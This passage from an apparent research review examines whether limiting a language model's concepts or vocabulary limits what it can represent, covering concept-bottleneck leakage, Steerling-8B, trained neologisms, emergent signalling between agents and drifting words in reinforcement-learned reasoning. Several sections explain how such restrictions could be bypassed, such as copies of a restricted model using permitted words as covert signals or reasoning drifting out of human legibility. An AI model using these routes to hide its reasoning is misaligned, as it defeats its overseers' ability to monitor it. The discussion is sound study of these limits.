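Mahinpei and colleagues also found that information about a missing concept can leak through the scores for other concepts. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts and trained a network to decide whether at least two were true. The network had named scores for only two of the concepts. When one of those two is true and the other false, the right answer depends entirely on the third. AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, and the best possible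 AUC using only the correct values of the two named concepts is 0.875. The network reached 0.999 because training had encoded information about the third concept in the scores for the first two.

Adding an unnamed score for the missing concept did not stop the leakage, and rounding every score to yes or no does not always stop it either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about an image.

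More recent work has tried to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts as leakage any accuracy above the best a predictor could achieve from the true concepts. By that measure, leakage in the experiment with digits would be 19 percentage points. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts so that their names no longer mean anything, after which a network that relies on their meaning should do no better than guessing. The paper's own image model showed no sign of leakage in its tests, but an older design leaked strongly.

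### Language models with named concepts

Predicting text takes far more concepts than recognizing a digit, because knowing that a story is about friendship does not determine whether the next word is "the" or "and". Barbiero and colleagues trained several small models on children's stories, using 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. The model that had to predict each token from the concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary model.

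Developers therefore usually add a second channel to carry whatever the named concepts leave out. This makes the model more fluent, but the second channel can also carry information about the named concepts. In experiments by Barbiero and colleagues, adding an unrestricted second channel brought perplexity close to that of an ordinary model, but changing a concept's score then had only about a third as much effect on the next token.

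In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) added a layer of named concepts and a layer of unnamed neurons to the model Llama 3. They tried to keep the named concepts out of the unnamed neurons by training a classifier to find them there and, at the same time, training the neurons to make the classifier fail. They then tested whether setting one concept to a high value made the model write about that subject. With four news topics, the success rate rose from 52 per cent without training against the classifier to 85 per cent with it. With 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, it rose from 21 to 76 per cent.

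The classifier was linear, so it could have missed some of the information, as linear probes for black and white discs did in OthelloGPT. Sun and colleagues showed that the named concepts had more control over the text, but not that the unnamed neurons contained no information about those concepts.

#### Steerling-8B

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a much larger attempt, the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs. It has about 33,000 named concepts, which an automatic system labelled in over a trillion tokens of training text, and about 101,000 unnamed ones that it learned by itself. Just before the model predicts a token, it splits its activations *h* into three parts:

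h = k + u + ε.

The named concepts supply *k*, the unnamed ones supply *u*, and *ε* is the residual. Because the last step is linear, a researcher can calculate exactly how much each part adds to a token's score.

Madsen and colleagues used several methods to limit leakage. For much of training, they often replaced the model's own concept scores with the correct labels, so that it could not rely on extra information in the scores. They also penalised correlations between the named and unnamed parts, and randomly dropped the residual so that the model would depend on it less. The named and unnamed parts still began to overlap in the last third of pretraining, and further training only partly separated them. Removing correlations may not be enough to prevent leakage, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that information still leaked between concepts in an image model whose concept scores were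 uncorrelated.

To measure how much the model relies on its concepts, Madsen and colleagues calculated

concept contribution = (|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|),

where *K*, *U* and *E* are the amounts that the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual add to a token's score. The average was 0.876. That sounds like a tight restriction, but the figure counts the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. It therefore does not show how much of a prediction comes from concepts that people chose.

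Because of the residual, the concepts also do not limit what the finished model can use. By definition, the residual contains everything the other two parts miss, so the three always add up to the original activations. When Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, its score on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a model that had one. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Guide Labs' announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B*, reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several tests. The residual may matter more during training, or those tests may not depend much on what it carries.

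Users can suppress a named concept in Steerling-8B without retraining it. The method pushes the activations away from the concept and also lowers the scores of tokens associated with it, which is a gentler form of constrained decoding. In a small model of similar design, Barbiero and colleagues found that suppressing a group of concepts reduced the probability of the associated tokens almost to zero. They measured token probabilities, so the result shows that suppression limits what the model expresses, but not whether the model still represented the concepts.

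Even a concept layer with no residual and no leakage would leave most of a model like Steerling-8B unrestricted, because the layer comes after all the others. The earlier layers can represent anything that helps with prediction, and attention carries their information across the text without passing it through the named concepts. A model could use an unnamed concept to plan several paragraphs, as long as the named concepts were enough to pick each token.

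## How models acquire or invent words for what they already distinguish

If a developer restricts only what a model can express, the restriction lasts until the model has words for the distinctions it makes internally. People can teach it these words, or it can develop its own. But a model may have suitable words and still not use them.

### Doubts that a model does not voice

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of classical Chinese, including histories, Buddhist sutras, medical texts and poems, with every English letter and Arabic numeral removed. They then measured the model's perplexity on three kinds of prompts, with 92 of each kind.

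| Kind of event | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The general Huo Qubing marched out from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented | Emperor Taizong ordered Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real, with an invented detail | Su Shi passed the imperial examination and presented the art of flying | 132.8 |

By this measure, invented events were 2.39 times as surprising to the model as real ones. The researchers also generated 30 to 50 responses to each prompt and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These phrases appeared in 3.5 per cent of responses about unfamiliar subjects and 8.3 per cent of responses about familiar ones. When a prompt described the explorer Zhang Qian returning from India with the art of flight, the model wrote that the emperor was greatly pleased.

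Classical Chinese has many ways to admit ignorance, and the training texts often use them, so vocabulary was not the obstacle. Ministers in the histories say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving detailed and confident advice, so the model seems to have learned the phrase as politeness. This could explain why it expressed more doubt about familiar subjects. However, the difference comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues regard it as only suggestive.

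They ran similar tests on four sizes of GPT-2 and three Japanese models, bringing the total to eight. GPT-2's perplexity was 1.70 times as high for invented events as for real ones in the smallest version and 2.51 times as high in the largest. The largest Japanese model showed the same pattern, but the two smaller ones did not. None of the eight used phrases expressing doubt significantly more often when the subject was unfamiliar. The largest GPT-2, for example, gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion. This part of the study was small, with 30 questions for the English models and 10 for the Japanese ones, and counting set phrases would miss doubt expressed in other ways.

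It is doubtful whether the model's surprise amounts to knowledge. The phrase about Huo Qubing leaving Longxi appears 40 times in the training text, while the phrase for conquering the Arab Empire never appears. The second phrase may have surprised the model because the wording was new, without the model representing whether the event happened. Likewise, the art of flying would be odd in any record of an examination, whoever presented it. A stricter test would swap the generals in two real campaigns, so that the true and false sentences used the same names and places.

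Researchers calculate perplexity by comparing a model's predictions with the text. To express doubt, the model would have to represent its own surprise in a form that affects what it writes next. Chen and colleagues did not probe for such a representation.

Even if a model represented that a military campaign was unfamiliar to it, it would have little reason to say so. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a historian would write next, and historians describing a campaign seldom say they have never heard of it. Further training can change this. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to state how confident it was, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy well. A developer who relies on a model not reporting something it represents therefore has to consider that anyone who can fine-tune the model might train it to report it.

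### Teaching a model a new word

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words for concepts that machines have and humans lack. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo may have chosen it because of a pattern that no human had noticed. Using an existing word for such a pattern could mislead researchers into thinking they understood it.

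The three researchers accept that it may always be possible to describe a new concept in existing words, but say that the descriptions could be too long to be useful. Without the word "house", English speakers would need a description every time they mentioned one, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This argument supports new words as a convenience, and leaves open whether any machine concept is impossible to describe without them.

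The same paper introduced a way to add a word to a finished model. A language model turns each token it reads into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers add a token, *c*, with its own embedding, *e*, and freeze the rest of the model. They then put the new word into prompts such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a *c* answer" and pair each prompt with a response that shows the concept. In the simplest version, training looks for the embedding that minimises

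average of −log p(response | prompt, e).

Gradient descent changes only *e*, so the model learns the word from how people use it, without a definition.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They used 2,100 training examples for each word and a more elaborate loss, which also trained the model to prefer the example responses to its usual ones. The table shows how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour (0 per cent) to that of the training examples (100 per cent). The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, had another model summarise its answers, and tried the summary in place of the word.

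| Meaning of the new word | Effect of the word | Effect of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% |
| One-sentence answer | 98% | 98% |
| Answer that often uses "like" | 103% | 32% |
| Flattering answer | 103% | 100% |
| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% |

Gemma defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although nobody had trained it on descriptions of the word. It could evidently express some of what it had learned from the examples in ordinary English.

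Some of Gemma's explanations made little sense to people. When Hewitt and colleagues asked it for synonyms of a word that stood for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack". They then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, and the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The phrase also shortened the answers of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

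Other odd synonyms probably reflect the embedding a new word started with more than the meaning it acquired in training. The researchers started each word from the embedding for "accurate" or "single". The short-answer word started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". The word about using "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone".

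The researchers also trained a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. English has no ordinary word for this. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 per cent when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma could also combine this word with new words for "short" and "containing numbers", though less reliably.

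Later studies have extended the method. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that new words controlled a model better than a common form of fine-tuning with the same data and settings. When they asked the model about a new word, it occasionally made up others. *Concept Tokens* (2026) reports that an embedding can also be trained on definitions alone. Using a new word for "hallucination" (a plausible falsehood) increased hallucinations, and telling the model to avoid what the word stood for reduced them.

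In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, Gemma could read the new words but not write them, because its output still covered only the original vocabulary. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) removes this limit by training a second list of numbers for the output, so that the model can also write the new word.

If a developer has restricted a model's language, these results mean that anyone with access to its weights may be able to add a missing word with little effort. Since the rest of the network stays frozen, the word can only draw on what the network can already do. It may not work quite like an ordinary word, because gradient descent can find values for an embedding that no natural word would have. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that some trained embeddings were unusually large. Training the word also requires examples of the concept, which are hard to get if no human understands it.

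### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

Chess offers a way around this difficulty because a program can demonstrate a concept by playing. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games or reading about them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes how researchers looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that might be new to people and chose positions that illustrated them. Four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title tried to find the best moves, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried again.

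For one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four positions before the training and in two of four afterwards. In one position, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to the natural square. The pawn's advance left a weakness that AlphaZero could exploit later.

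Two successes in four positions could easily be luck, so this is slight evidence that the grandmaster had learned a general concept. The grandmaster understood the bishop move and explained it using ordinary chess terms. AlphaZero had no language, yet people could learn from its moves and put what they learned into words. A developer who wants to stop a model from passing on dangerous knowledge would therefore have to limit what it can demonstrate as well as what it can say.

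### Signals that agents invent

Models can also develop signals for each other without a human teacher. Researchers usually study this with the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In a simple version, rain and sun are equally likely, and a sender sees the weather and turns on a red or a blue light. A receiver sees only the light and picks up an umbrella or a sun hat. Both players get a reward if the choice suits the weather.

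Each player has four possible rules, which makes 16 combinations. The receiver always chooses correctly in two of them, one where red means rain and blue means sun, and one where the meanings are swapped. The receiver is always wrong in another two. In the remaining 12, at least one player ignores the available information, so the receiver is right half the time.

Players can find a working code by trial and error. Suppose each one draws a ball from an urn to decide what to do, with one ball for each option and a separate urn for each situation. After every success, both players return the balls they drew and add another of the same kind. If the first success is rain, red, umbrella, the chance of success the next time it rains rises from one half to

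2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 0.61.

Red has also become a poor signal for sun, because the receiver now responds to it with a hat only a third of the time. Blue still works half the time, so the players are more likely to reinforce it as the signal for sun, even though neither light meant anything at the start.

#### How vocabulary size affects the code

With three equally likely kinds of weather and only two lights, the players can succeed at most two-thirds of the time. If the sender can use two lights in a row, four messages are possible, which is enough. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) uses messages long enough that the number of symbols is not a limit.

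A smaller vocabulary can produce a more systematic code. In 2017, Satwik Kottur and colleagues trained two networks to communicate about 64 objects that differed in shape, colour and style. When the networks had enough symbols to give every object its own, they could succeed without describing the objects' properties separately. When the researchers cut the vocabulary and removed one network's memory of earlier messages, the other learned to ask about one property at a time, and the network without memory learned to reply with one of four values. The networks then did much better on objects they had not seen in training.

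Vocabulary size is only one influence on the codes agents develop. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes an earlier argument that agents develop a code with reusable parts only when they must tell meanings apart and the code must be easy to learn. The paper itself studies language models with fixed weights, which can build up a code only from what they remember of earlier rounds. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) warns that fixing the vocabulary size before training, as researchers usually do, may affect the results, and suggests letting agents add symbols as they go.

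Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, gave two agents seven meaningless tokens and a task in which each needed to know the other's private state. The agents had no word for "I" and no built-in representation of themselves, but their messages came to carry mainly the sender's own state. The task rewarded this, and Wu and Xiao had predicted it. When the environment repeated an agent's messages back to it, sometimes wrongly, the agents also learned to detect the difference between the messages they had sent and the ones that came back, which Wu and Xiao had not predicted. They take no position on whether such agents have experiences.

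Agents invent a code this way only if they have a reason to communicate and can practice with a partner. If a developer trained several copies of a restricted model to cooperate, the copies might use permitted words as arbitrary signals for things the restricted language could not describe.

### Odd words in models' reasoning

Some models have also begun to use words strangely in the reasoning they write before answering. This happened during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use as part of the training for many recent models. In this method, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

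The reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, contains phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that o3 used "marinade" more than 8,000 times as often on a set of science puzzles as ordinary human text does. Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, found that 0.55 per cent of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent for GPT-5, according to a commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours*. The non-Latin words often made sense in otherwise English sentences.

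Belshaw (2026) relays a report from Anthropic that its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sometimes used invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long training runs, then returned to normal language when answering people. Users do see some of Claude's style, which they call "Claudish". The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes it as a very compressed use of existing technical terms such as "load-bearing". Some users have responded by telling models to write only in Simplified Technical English, the controlled language used in aircraft manuals.

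#### Competing explanations

1a3orn sets out several possible causes and what each would predict.

| Possible cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The new usage helps the model reason more efficiently | Removing the odd words would make its answers much worse |
| The words happened to accompany successful reasoning, so training reinforced them by accident | Removing them would make little difference |
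| Filler helps the model break out of repetitive reasoning | The words would come in long runs, and less often in models that can use tools |
| Usage drifts at random because nothing rewards ordinary English | Penalising odd words would cost nothing |
| Two learned habits interfere with each other | The words would appear mostly on unusual questions |

Some evidence suggests that unusual language can be useful. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model solved more mathematical problems when it could switch between English and Chinese than when restricted to one. When the developers of DeepSeek-R1 penalised such mixing, performance fell slightly. However, mixing two existing languages is different from inventing words. Another 2025 study found that removing illegible passages from models' reasoning made their answers considerably worse, but the models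 may have done worse only because the edited text was unlike their training data.

Other oddities look accidental. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigated why ChatGPT had begun to mention goblins so often. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language, which tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI trained later models on model-written answers. There is no sign that the word expressed a new concept.

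Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* disagree about whether drift is the normal result of reinforcement learning. One, who helped study o3, says that words had already shifted in meaning before the model's safety training, and that the long repetitions mostly appeared afterwards. Another replies that most other companies' models reason in something close to ordinary English, so the cause may be how OpenAI trained o3 or the text it started from. Companies seldom publish enough about their training to settle this.

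#### A test on small models

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain why reinforcement learning permits drift. If *x* is the question, *z* the reasoning and *y* the correct answer, the expected reward is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z),

where the sum covers every possible piece of reasoning. The wording of *z* matters only through its effect on the answer. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of written solutions, by contrast, pulls the wording towards those solutions.

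They also prove that limiting drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. The proof is weaker evidence about strange words than it seems, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. People sometimes get answers wrong, so a model that became completely certain of the right ones would count as drifting without limit, even if it wrote perfect English.

They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, using both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, with five runs of each. They then showed other models part of a trained model's reasoning, without the question, and checked whether those models could guess the trained model's answer. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. Separate runs of the same model also had more trouble following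 each other, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. Qwen showed almost no such drift. It could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering.

Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift happens when a model has to learn something new. They tested three models on one set of problems, and the conclusion rests largely on the contrast between Qwen and the other two. Their test also can't fully separate new usage from muddled reasoning. In one example, a model confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They interpret this as a change in what the model's words refer to, but it could be a mistake.

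Nobody seems to have tried this kind of training on a model that learned only a restricted language. If the model needed a concept to solve a problem, training could reward it for using a permitted word in a new sense. Constrained decoding could not prevent this, because it only restricts which words the model can output.
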